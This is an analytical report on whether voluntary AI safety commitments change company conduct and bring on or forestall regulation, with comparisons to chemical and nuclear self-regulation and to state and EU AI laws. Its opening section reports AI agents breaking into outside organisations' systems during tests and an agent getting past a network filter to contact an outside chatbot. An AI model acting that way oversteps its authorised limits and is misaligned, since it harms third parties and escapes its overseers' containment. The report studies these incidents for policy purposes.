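Both companies nevertheless stopped some of their work later that year, although no law required them to. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. In response, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

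Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped work again in September after an agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. It said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

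These decisions are good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up revenue for safety without a legal order. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September without waiting for OpenAI, and Google announced a new frontier model eight days later. In the two-company example, the only careful company ends up worse off than if it had been careless too, so OpenAI must have faced consequences or held values that the example leaves out.

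A company whose agents break into other people's computers can expect lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers. Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI by 9 September. An agent that goes beyond its instructions is also a bad product, whatever one thinks about catastrophic risk. A bank, for example, would not want to give it access to customers' accounts. OpenAI's staff may also have been alarmed, but the pauses can be explained without assuming this.

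The companies chose when to stop and what the pause covered, and they could decide when it was safe to resume. They also mostly acted after something had gone wrong. This can work for break-ins that the victim survives, since the developer can fix the fault before the next one. It would be far less useful if the first serious failure killed many people.

OpenAI did take precautions with one model that had not been involved in a comparable accident. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest capability level in its framework, in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical, and two days later it began a limited release with the most dangerous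 cyber abilities restricted. The framework seems to have affected how OpenAI handled the model, but the Hugging Face attack had happened less than a month earlier, so OpenAI might have tightened its controls anyway.

### Whether the commitments caused the conduct

In February, Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause, and that summer it paused some of its training. A company can therefore abandon such a commitment, or pause without being bound by one. Commitments may still have some influence, because staff who have spent years writing rules about when to stop may find it easier to stop, even when a rule no longer applies.

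Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did and whether they would have done it anyway. They praise a web page on which Anthropic matches each of its commitments to the actions it has taken. The page is useful, but a list of actions can't show which ones the company had already planned.

Comparing companies that signed with companies that didn't would be more informative, but almost every major American developer signed the 2023 commitments, and there are too few frontier developers for reliable statistics. The chemical industry offers a better test, because hundreds of American firms stayed out of its main voluntary programme and the law required all large plants to report their emissions.

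### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The main US chemical trade association created Responsible Care in 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% over the 1980s. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as pollution prevention and plant safety. Each firm set its own targets, as AI companies do in their frameworks, and assessed its own progress. It sent the association the results, signed by its chief executive, but no outsider had to check them. The association had not expelled any member for failing to follow the codes.

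In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox examined 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size and line of business.

Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to join. After the programme began, non-members sped up their annual emission cuts by about 11 percentage points, but members by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned outsiders' attention towards firms that had not joined. Another possible reason is that members had already made the cheapest cuts.

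Members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than similar plants, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox adjusted for fixed differences between firms. They therefore advise caution about claiming that the program made its members worse. They are more confident that it did not make members improve faster than other firms.

Firms chose whether to join Responsible Care, which makes a simple comparison of members and non-members unreliable. A firm that joined because it was struggling to control its pollution and wanted advice might improve slowly even though the programme helped, making the programme look worse than it was. If firms joined because they were about to clean up anyway, the programme would look better than it was.

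Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to solve this by using pressures that affected whether a firm joined but did not directly affect the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join, which would make its Louisiana plant a member for reasons unrelated to that plant's own pollution. This works only if responding to the pressure in New Jersey doesn't also make it much cheaper to cut pollution in Louisiana. The researchers used statistical tests to check this assumption.

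Their early analysis covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, measured pollution per employee, and found no average reduction from membership. In some versions, members' toxic air pollution was 7% to 9% higher than it would otherwise have been, which would cancel just over a year of the industry's normal progress. Their final estimate, from a larger set of plants, was a 15.9% increase in toxicity-weighted pollution. The size of the increase is uncertain, but neither team found the improvement the programme was supposed to produce.

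### Accidents and outside certification

The same two economists reached a much more favourable result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership in Responsible Care prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate fell to 0.66. The two methods gave very different results, but even the lower estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

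A likely reason for the difference is that a firm suffers much more of the harm from an explosion than from gradual emissions. An explosion destroys equipment, interrupts production and quickly makes the news. Gradual emissions mostly harm the neighbours, who may never know which plant made them ill. Voluntary AI standards may work similarly. OpenAI had a strong reason to act when its agents attacked another company, but a developer has less reason to act on harms that are hard to trace to its model, such as a gradual increase in successful fraud.

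Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical firm harmed other firms more after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry created its self-regulatory institution. Firms could benefit whether or not they reduced their own pollution. King and Lenox call this kind of protection a "smoke screen", because a shared standard makes careful and careless firms look alike.

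In 2005 the chemical industry began requiring certification by outsiders, which was the most obvious remedy. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

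These results do not rule out a small benefit from certification, since it could be hard to detect. They are still discouraging for the White House Accord, which depends heavily on outside auditors. A chemical firm could pass without reducing its emissions because the pollution code set no level for them, and ISO/IEC 42001 certification has a similar limitation.

The industry's own figures are more favorable. The American Chemistry Council, as the trade association is now called, reports that its members' employee safety record is more than four times better than the US manufacturing average. This may be true, but firms that join could have been safer to begin with. The same objection applies to the Frontier Model Forum's higher scores.

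### Nuclear operators and INPO

American nuclear companies created a stronger form of self-regulation after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Their Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends experts, including staff from other nuclear companies, to review each plant about every two years. These reviews are much harder to ignore than a form that a company fills in about itself. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that some 13,000 experts had taken part in them and that chief executives received the criticism in person.

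GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a review by the US government's audit office, found that INPO had no legal authority over the companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did, and the industry had not set up INPO to replace it. King and Lenox report that INPO twice chose to show the NRC its assessment of a member. The NRC could then inspect for itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. A company that ignored its peers therefore risked losing the use of a plant worth billions of dollars.

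The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose work King and Lenox cite, considered INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. INPO's share of the improvement is hard to measure because the NRC also led efforts to make plants safer after Three Mile Island. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries almost all firms tend to join such programmes at the same time, which leaves nobody to compare them with. The effect of the White House Accord will be hard to measure for the same reason, since all six signatories joined on the same day.

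Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* gives King's view that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, have a clear and impartial way of checking compliance, and give members a forum for changing the rules. Responsible Care added outside checks in 2005 without obvious benefit, which suggests that checks do little unless a bad result has consequences, as it did at INPO.

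A presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling after BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. Bill Reilly, who co-chaired the commission, said the new organisation would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010). He evidently did not think the nuclear model would work without a regulator like the NRC.

### How far the comparison carries

Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies, and a serious accident at one would damage them all. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* says that nuclear companies supported INPO because they recognised that the actions of any one of them affected the rest. The report lists 27 INPO members, fewer than a fifth as many as the chemical association had in the 1990s, and a group that small can notice when one member does nothing.

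However, most nuclear companies sold electricity in separate regions and had few secrets from one another. A company would not lose customers by explaining how it had fixed a faulty valve. AI developers compete for the same customers worldwide, and their training methods are among their most valuable secrets. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic's training runs would learn a great deal that OpenAI could use. Evaluations by independent organizations are therefore more practical for AI than inspections by rivals, though independent evaluators would lack some of the knowledge that made INPO's teams credible.

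The United States also has no equivalent of the NRC for AI developers. CAISI can't order a developer to stop training a model. The government can threaten export restrictions like those it placed on Anthropic's models, but CAISI's tests had little influence on the decision to impose them. Such a threat may frighten developers, but it gives them little reason to follow a particular safety standard, since following it might not protect them.

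The chemical results probably apply best to commitments about ordinary, repeated behaviour, such as reporting incidents or protecting weights. They are weaker evidence about whether a company would hold back a catastrophic model. Chemical firms never had to decide whether to give up their most valuable product because of a danger nobody had yet seen, and their managers did not believe a rival might take over the whole market during a six-month delay.

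The chemical studies were also possible only because a law required plants to report their emissions. King and Lenox warn that such research would be almost impossible in many other industries, and AI is currently one of them. Developers could make it possible by recording the number of test runs and every time an agent leaves its test environment, and giving the figures to an independent body. If the rate fell sharply after a company adopted the Accord's controls, and fell less at companies that adopted them later, that would be fairly good evidence that the controls worked.

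## How voluntary standards can bring on or forestall regulation

A voluntary standard can make a law on the same subject easier to write and give some companies a reason to support one. It can also persuade voters and officials that a law is unnecessary. Both can happen at once. For example, a standard on outside audits might help Congress write an audit law while weakening support for a stricter law requiring developers to get a licence.

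### How a standard can lead to law

Legislators who want to regulate a new technology have to define their terms, set thresholds and decide what evidence companies must produce. This is easier when companies have already followed a standard for a year or two. Suppose developers promise to report every time an AI agent reaches a system outside its test environment. After a year, their reports would show which events the companies disagreed about, and legislators could write definitions that settle those cases.

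A company that follows a standard has already paid much of the cost of complying with a similar law, while its rivals have not. In the earlier two-company example, a careful company with a careless rival gets −1 and the rival gets 2. A law requiring both to be careful would give each 1, so the careful company would gain 2 and the careless one would lose 1. The careful company therefore has a good reason to lobby for the law.

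In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (Regulation, 2003), the economist Thomas Lyon describes a voluntary commitment that was followed by stricter regulation. DuPont was the world's leading producer of CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosols, but by the 1970s its patents had expired and profit margins were low. In 1987 the Montreal Protocol, an international agreement, called for a 50% cut in CFC production by 1999. After new evidence in March 1988 that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer, DuPont volunteered to stop making them by 1999. In June 1990, governments amended the Protocol to end production by 2000. DuPont gained more than any other company because it had a large lead in developing substitutes.

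DuPont was the largest producer, so its promise to stop showed governments, more convincingly than lobbying could have, that the substitutes were practical and reasonably cheap. Governments could therefore expect other producers to stop too. Lyon says many people credited DuPont with bringing about the tighter rules, but the new scientific evidence arrived at the same time and probably had a large effect of its own.

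Anthropic's position in September 2026 was somewhat similar. It had published the first company safety framework, and its chief executive was asking the government to regulate every American frontier developer. If Anthropic can afford outside auditors, it is harder for Google to argue that they cost too much. However, a company can be reluctant to show that it can afford such measures if the authorities might respond by asking more of it than of its rivals. Dana and Nadler (2019) mention this possibility in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, in their review of earlier work on environmental regulation.

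A company that asks for a law usually wants one that suits its own business. In 1977, American producers of high-sulphur coal joined environmentalists in persuading Congress to require scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, on all new coal-fired power units. Units burning low-sulphur coal needed scrubbers too, so that coal lost much of its cost advantage. An AI law based on the largest developers' frameworks could similarly require a testing team that only those developers could afford.

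### The forestalling model

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models forestalling as a contest between companies and the people who want a law. Because campaigning is expensive, companies can prevent a campaign by voluntarily giving people enough of what they want that the rest is not worth fighting for. The model adapts economists' models of how a company keeps competitors out of its market, normally by making entry less profitable for them. The companies in this model instead keep campaigners out of politics by making them better off.

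Suppose a law is worth 10 to campaigners, who would have to spend 4 for a 60% chance of getting it. Without a standard, the campaign has an expected benefit of 6 and a cost of 4, so it is worth running. Then the companies adopt a voluntary standard worth v to the campaigners, and it stays in place whether or not there is a campaign. A law would now add only 10 − v to what the campaigners already have, so they will campaign only if

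(10 − v) × 0.6 > 4.

This is true only if v is below about 3.3. The companies can therefore stop the campaign with a standard worth slightly more than 3.3, about a third as much as the law.

The campaigners gain from this because they get 3.3 for nothing, whereas the campaign would have left them with an average of 2 after its cost. But the expected protection has fallen from 6 to about 3.3, so anyone who would have benefited from the law without helping to pay for the campaign is worse off. A campaign group's decision to accept a standard is therefore weak evidence that the standard protects the public as well as trying to get a law would have.

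The result depends on how likely the campaign is to succeed and how much it costs:

| Chance of getting the law | Cost of campaigning | Expected protection with no standard | Standard needed to stop the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 4 | 6 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 4 | 9 | 5.6 |
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 6.7 |

With a 30% chance of success, nobody campaigns because the expected benefit of 3 is less than the cost, so the companies don't need to offer anything. With a 90% chance, they have to offer more than half of what the law would provide. If campaigning costs only 2, the standard needed to stop a campaign is worth more than the campaign's expected result, so preventing the campaign would increase protection. Companies might still offer such a standard if the law's last few requirements were much more expensive than the rest.

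Lyon and his co-authors argued that forestalling regulation is unlikely to harm the public, because people who find the standard inadequate can still campaign, and they have saved their money in the meantime. The argument is reasonable when people can see what the companies are doing. But if the companies keep only half of a standard that appears to be worth 3.4, the campaigners get 1.7 and may not find out. Wang and colleagues found that AI companies' promises are hard to check.

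Maxwell and colleagues also tested part of the model with data on releases of toxic chemicals. They measured the threat of regulation by growth in conservation group membership, and found that companies cut their releases when the threat increased. This supports the idea that companies act to avoid a law, although membership growth might also mean that the companies' customers and staff cared more about pollution. The finding does not show that the voluntary cuts prevented any laws.

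### Boycotts, regulators and delay

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad 2015) models a similar contest over time and adds boycotts. In the model, a boycott makes self-regulation more likely if there is no public regulator, but public regulation more likely if there is one. The published version adds that, without an active regulator, pressure on companies helps activists and hurts the companies. With an active regulator, companies have another reason to regulate themselves, because doing so may keep the regulator from stepping in.

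The United States has no active regulator for frontier AI, so under the model, pressure from customers or activists there is more likely to produce another voluntary promise than a rule. The same pressure would be more likely to produce a rule in a country with an active AI regulator.

Egorov and Harstad also found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. A regulator who thinks a company may soon act on its own can wait and avoid the expense of writing a rule, but the company has less reason to hurry while the regulator waits. The harm from delay depends on how quickly the danger grows, so a two-year wait is much more serious for frontier AI than for a factory whose emissions stay roughly constant.

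Government-run voluntary programmes can also encourage industries to oppose regulation. In early 1993 the Clinton administration floated several energy taxes, but it gave up by June after fierce opposition. Its climate plan later that year relied on voluntary programmes and subsidies, including $200 million a year to encourage energy-efficient technology. Lyon argues in *Regulation* that an industry has more reason to fight a bill, and less reason to regulate itself in the meantime, if it expects such a programme to follow the bill's defeat. An AI developer could reason the same way if it expected the government to replace a failed licensing bill with free testing and an undemanding pledge.

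It is hard to tell from history how often voluntary standards forestall regulation. Dana and Nadler note that many activists began pressuring companies because they thought Congress was too slow or too easily blocked. So where there are many voluntary standards and few laws, legislation may have been unlikely from the start, and the standards may have filled the gap without causing it. Experiments avoid this problem by telling randomly chosen people about different standards and comparing their answers.

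### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports the most thorough experiments on whether voluntary standards forestall regulation. The researchers asked American voters, environmental activists and government officials about six possible laws, such as a ban on selling bluefin tuna and a rule requiring all new cars to get at least 60 miles per gallon.

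Each person gave an opinion on the law, read about a voluntary programme, and then gave an opinion on the law again. In the tuna case, some people read that all fishing companies had agreed to stay out of 40% of the waters where the fish live, and others read that the figure was 20%. Another version said that only half of the companies had agreed. The researchers measured the change in support for each law on a scale from 0 to 100.

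Malhotra, Monin and Tomz recruited two groups of activists: 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and 1,722 people who had signed a petition on climate change. They also surveyed 1,708 members of the public and 923 officials. The table shows how support changed among the activists and officials, using figures from *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018). Each activist and official answered questions on three laws, and the ranges cover the results for the first, second and third law they saw.

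| Voluntary programme | Audubon affiliates | Petition signers | Officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies, ambitious | −20 to −21 | −17 to −19 | −11 to −12 |
| All companies, modest | −13 to −16 | −10 to −13 | −7 to −10 |
| Half of companies, ambitious | −2 to −3 | −1 | −2 to +1 |
| Half of companies, modest | −1 to −3 | 0 to +1 | −2 to +1 |

A modest programme that covered the whole industry had a much larger effect than an ambitious one that covered half of it. Activists reacted more strongly than officials, which is surprising because one might expect activists to be the most suspicious of companies. Their support for regulation may have been higher to begin with, so it had further to fall.

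Public support for regulation also fell, and it fell more when every company took part, but whether the programme was ambitious or modest made no difference. If voters generally behave like this, an industry that wants to reassure them gains much more from getting every company to sign than from making the commitments more demanding.

A later survey of 608 officials tested more levels of participation. Averaged over four laws, support fell by about 13 points when all companies joined a voluntary agreement, 8 points when 95% joined, 5 points when 75% joined, and 1 to 3 points when about half joined. Going from 95% to 100% made about as much difference as going from half to 95%. Perhaps officials think an agreement solves the problem if every company joins, but still see a need for a law if a few stay out.

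In a working paper, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) wrote that they saw the effect only when nearly all companies joined. The published article says only that the effect was strongest when all joined, which fits the data better. Most people judged a whole-industry programme and a half-industry programme one after the other, and the comparison probably made the half-industry programme look worse. When the researchers kept only the first programme each person saw, on the first law, the half-industry programmes lowered support by 6 to 8 points among Audubon affiliates and by 4 points among officials.

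Asking people for their opinion twice could have suggested to them that they should change it. Malhotra and colleagues checked this in 2018 with about 4,000 more people, some of whom gave an opinion only after reading about the programme, and got similar results. Only 9% of the officials they invited to the first survey completed it, and only 6% of those invited to the second. More than three-quarters of the officials who responded worked in local government. The programmes were hypothetical, and the questions asked people to suppose that companies would take the steps described. Someone who doubts that AI companies will keep their promises would presumably react less.

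Neil Malhotra (Stanford GSB, 2019) explained how voluntary standards likely forestall regulation. Companies may exceed legal requirements to signal that they are dealing with a problem themselves, so that strict rules seem unnecessary. Many voters will accept this signal because they have little time to study each industry.

### Announcements that raised support

Dana and Nadler reached a different result in two studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. They found that company announcements could increase public support for a law requiring the practice, although the effect depended on people's political orientation. They had considered that an announcement might make people think companies were already dealing with the problem, or might make them notice a problem that needed regulation.

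Companies may also be persuasive because people expect them to oppose regulation. The American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility* describes a related project on whether, for instance, customers and shareholders of a big energy company would be more willing to accept climate science and support climate laws if the company publicly accepted climate change. An AI company's warning about its own models could have the same effect, except on people who think the warning is meant to advertise how powerful the models are.

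The two sets of results may be compatible, because the researchers asked about different laws. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what companies had already started to do. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went much further than the voluntary programme, such as a ban on genetically modified food after companies had agreed to label it. A voluntary standard might well increase support for a law that requires the same thing and reduce support for a stricter one.

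This also fits the forestalling example. Advocates of a ban gain less from it once companies have dealt with the worst of the problem. A law requiring only what the best companies already do adds less protection, but people can see that it is practical and would bind the companies that have done nothing.

The share of companies taking part may also explain some of the difference. Malhotra and colleagues found the largest effects when every company in an industry had joined, which leaves no obvious offender to regulate. When only one restaurant chain stops buying eggs from caged hens, customers may wonder why its competitors haven't. The wording of the questions could also have mattered. Malhotra and colleagues told people that companies were acting "without being required by the government", which may have suggested that a law was unnecessary.

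No comparable experiment on AI seems to exist. The nearest evidence is the Reuters/Ipsos survey of September 2026, in which most Americans thought AI firms had done too little. Companies had been making public safety commitments for three years by then, but had not convinced most people that the problem was under control. Without those commitments, though, the share who thought firms had done too little could have been even higher.

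A fairly cheap experiment could settle more of this. Researchers could tell some people that all the major developers had signed the White House Accord, tell others that two had refused, and tell a third group nothing about it. They could then ask everyone about two laws, one requiring the outside audits the Accord describes and another requiring a licence to train a frontier model. If the environmental results also hold for AI, learning about the Accord would increase support for the first law and reduce support for the second. Telling half of each group about the attack on Hugging Face would show whether a recent failure cancels the Accord's reassuring effect.

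### What decides the direction

Coverage has the clearest evidence behind it, but a standard that every developer follows, which does the most to reduce risk, is also the kind most likely to make officials lose interest in a law. The Accord's six signatories include most of the leading American developers, which may be enough to reassure the public. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers did not sign, so supporters of a law can still point to companies outside the Accord. The signatories also have a reason to want those companies bound by law, at least the American ones that Congress can easily reach.

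A visible failure can undo the reassurance by making a law more likely to pass and a campaign cheaper to run. If an accident raised the chance of success in the earlier example to 90% and halved the cost to 2, the value of the standard needed to prevent a campaign would rise from 3.3 to about 7.8. An accident can also lead to a voluntary programme first, as when the chemical industry created Responsible Care after the Bhopal disaster. But people are less likely to accept a new promise if companies were already following a similar one when the accident happened.

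A voluntary standard's failures can bring on regulation only if people hear about them. The Accord's auditors report to a company's own board, so they could find serious faults for years while the standard still looked successful from outside. If companies had to report serious incidents publicly, a weak standard would be much less likely to forestall a law.

Companies have little reason to offer a strong standard without a credible threat of law, and a stronger threat should get a stronger standard. But if the threat disappears as soon as they sign, they can let the standard weaken. If Aalok Mehta is right that the US government was not considering a law for the near future, the federal threat behind the Accord was probably weak. The companies may have been more worried about their reputations, a future Congress or the states.

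Governments can also give companies a stake in future regulation. Under President George W. Bush, the US government promised that companies which cut greenhouse gas emissions early would receive credit if Congress later made cuts compulsory. The administration was also asking industry for voluntary pledges, which reduced the demand for a law. Lyon points out that the credits increased that demand, because they would be worth something only if a law passed. The aluminium company Alcoa, which had cut its emissions by 22.5% from their 1990 level, testified in favour of mandatory climate legislation and wanted past cuts to count when emission permits were allocated.

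A government could make a similar promise to AI developers. For example, it could offer companies with two years of good independent audits a lighter first inspection under any future licensing law. Developers with clean records would then lose that benefit if the law never passed. Lyon warned that companies would exaggerate what they would otherwise have emitted and claim credit for cuts they had planned anyway. Developers could likewise present their existing tests as new precautions, so an independent party would have to record each company's practices at the start.

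An expiry date would force legislators to return to the subject. An accord could end after 18 months unless an independent review found that companies had kept it, with a vote on a prepared bill scheduled for the same month. Campaigners could then spend less to get legislators' attention. If this cut their costs in the example from 4 to 2, companies would need a standard worth 6.7 to dissuade them from campaigning. Companies would also have a reason to keep good records, because they would need to show the reviewers that the standard had worked.

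There is little direct evidence on how well expiry dates would work for this purpose. Legislators could extend the accord at the last minute to avoid a difficult vote, or let it lapse without passing the bill, which would leave less protection than before. It would be safer to pass the law at the start and suspend it for as long as the review found the standard was working. Companies would then lose their exemption if legislators did nothing, but the government would first have to win the vote that voluntary standards are often meant to avoid.

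## Which voluntary AI standards have become law

Published company safety frameworks are the clearest example of a voluntary AI standard becoming law. Companies first wrote these frameworks for themselves, and in May 2024 the Seoul signatories promised to publish theirs. California made publication a legal duty in 2025, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws together for their focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and cites signs of a consensus that rules for frontier models should focus on such frameworks.

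### From the Seoul commitments to California's SB 53

California's legislature first tried a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and let the state sue those that didn't. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics also argued that using a fixed threshold to decide which models to cover might eventually include routine models and miss smaller ones that more efficient training had made dangerous.

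Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a group of experts to propose a different approach. The group, called the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published its recommendations in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. That September, Newsom signed SB 53, which was meant to implement them. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, SB 53 is much narrower than the vetoed bill and takes a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

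The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, as SB 53 is formally known, requires them to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Much of the rest resembles the Seoul text, with some important differences:

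| | Seoul commitments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Company promises to publish one | Company must publish one and follow it |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Company chooses | Company chooses |
| A model that is too dangerous | Company promises not to develop or release it | Company describes how it reviews the risk before release |
| Serious incidents | No deadline for reporting | Report to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
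| Changing the framework | No set procedure | Publish the new version and the reasons within 30 days |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

Before SB 53, a company that ignored its own framework risked embarrassment, and perhaps an FTC case if it had misled customers. Now California's attorney general can seek a penalty for the breach even if no one has been harmed. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* adds that employees who suffer retaliation for reporting a danger can sue. This protection could matter as much as the penalties, since employees are the most likely to notice when a company skips a test.

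The fine itself is small. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. A public lawsuit by the state would probably cost it more, through lost customers and closer attention from other regulators.

SB 53 lets companies decide what to put in their frameworks. The Seoul signatories promised to hold back a model if they could not make it safe enough, but California only requires a company to describe how it makes that decision. A company can be penalised for breaking a firm promise to pause if the promise is in its framework, so its lawyers have a reason to suggest "we will consider pausing" instead.

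A company can also remove a promise from the framework that SB 53 requires. In February 2026, when the law was already in force, Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause. Even if that commitment had been part of the framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new version and its reasons, and the state could not have insisted on the old wording.

### New York and Illinois

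New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The original text would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the bill much closer to SB 53. As a result, New York also made the framework law without the duty to hold back a dangerous model.

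The amended law is stricter than California's in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeated violations. The law also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it is too early to know how well it works.

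Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires an outside audit every year. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it is the only one of the three state laws that requires this. Without an audit, a state depends largely on the company or a whistleblower to reveal a breach. An auditor could find that a developer had released a model before finishing the tests in its framework, even if nobody inside reported it.

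A state law can affect a developer's work everywhere, because companies generally train one model for the whole country. The GW Regulatory Studies Center thinks many developers will comply with the strictest common standard wherever they operate, which would make the three states' rules a national standard in practice. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework.

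### The EU's code of practice

In Europe, the law came before the detailed voluntary code. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft, but it gives little detail on how to do so. Independent experts then wrote a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, after consulting companies, researchers and campaign groups. Its safety and security chapter commits each signatory to a framework much like the ones leading companies already had.

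A company that refuses to sign the code must still meet the duties in the Act. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets them. Meta refused when the code came out, so it has to find another way to persuade the European Commission that it complies. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, large enough to affect a decision about a single product. Four months is too short to tell how readily the Commission will use this power.

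The code also retains more of the Seoul promise than the American state laws do. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They set their own criteria for this, but the Commission can object that the criteria are too weak.

This arrangement avoids the main weakness of a purely voluntary standard, since a company that leaves the code still has its legal duties. A code is also easier to update than a statute when testing methods improve. The drawback is that companies have more influence over the details than they would over those of an ordinary regulation, and they know more about their models than the officials who check the result.

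### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal began as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released in June 2026. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) says the draft would have created the first comprehensive federal AI regime. Hendrix notes that DLA Piper's lawyers thought its rules for frontier developers drew on the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

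The draft also covered research, education, fraud and the workforce. It would have given CAISI $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), or five times the annual sum in H.R. 9363. A single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees, so its sponsors divided it. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), eleven bills carrying most of the package had cleared the House Science Committee by September, but none had reached the House floor.

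The safety rules went into a separate bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, or H.R. 9925. It sets three levels of duty, and a developer at a higher level also has all the duties below it. US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the thresholds, with revenue and spending counted over the previous three years:

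| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on developing AI | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an outside audit every year; register with the government |
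| Very large frontier | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on developing AI | Hire a licensed organisation to judge whether its safety measures are good enough |

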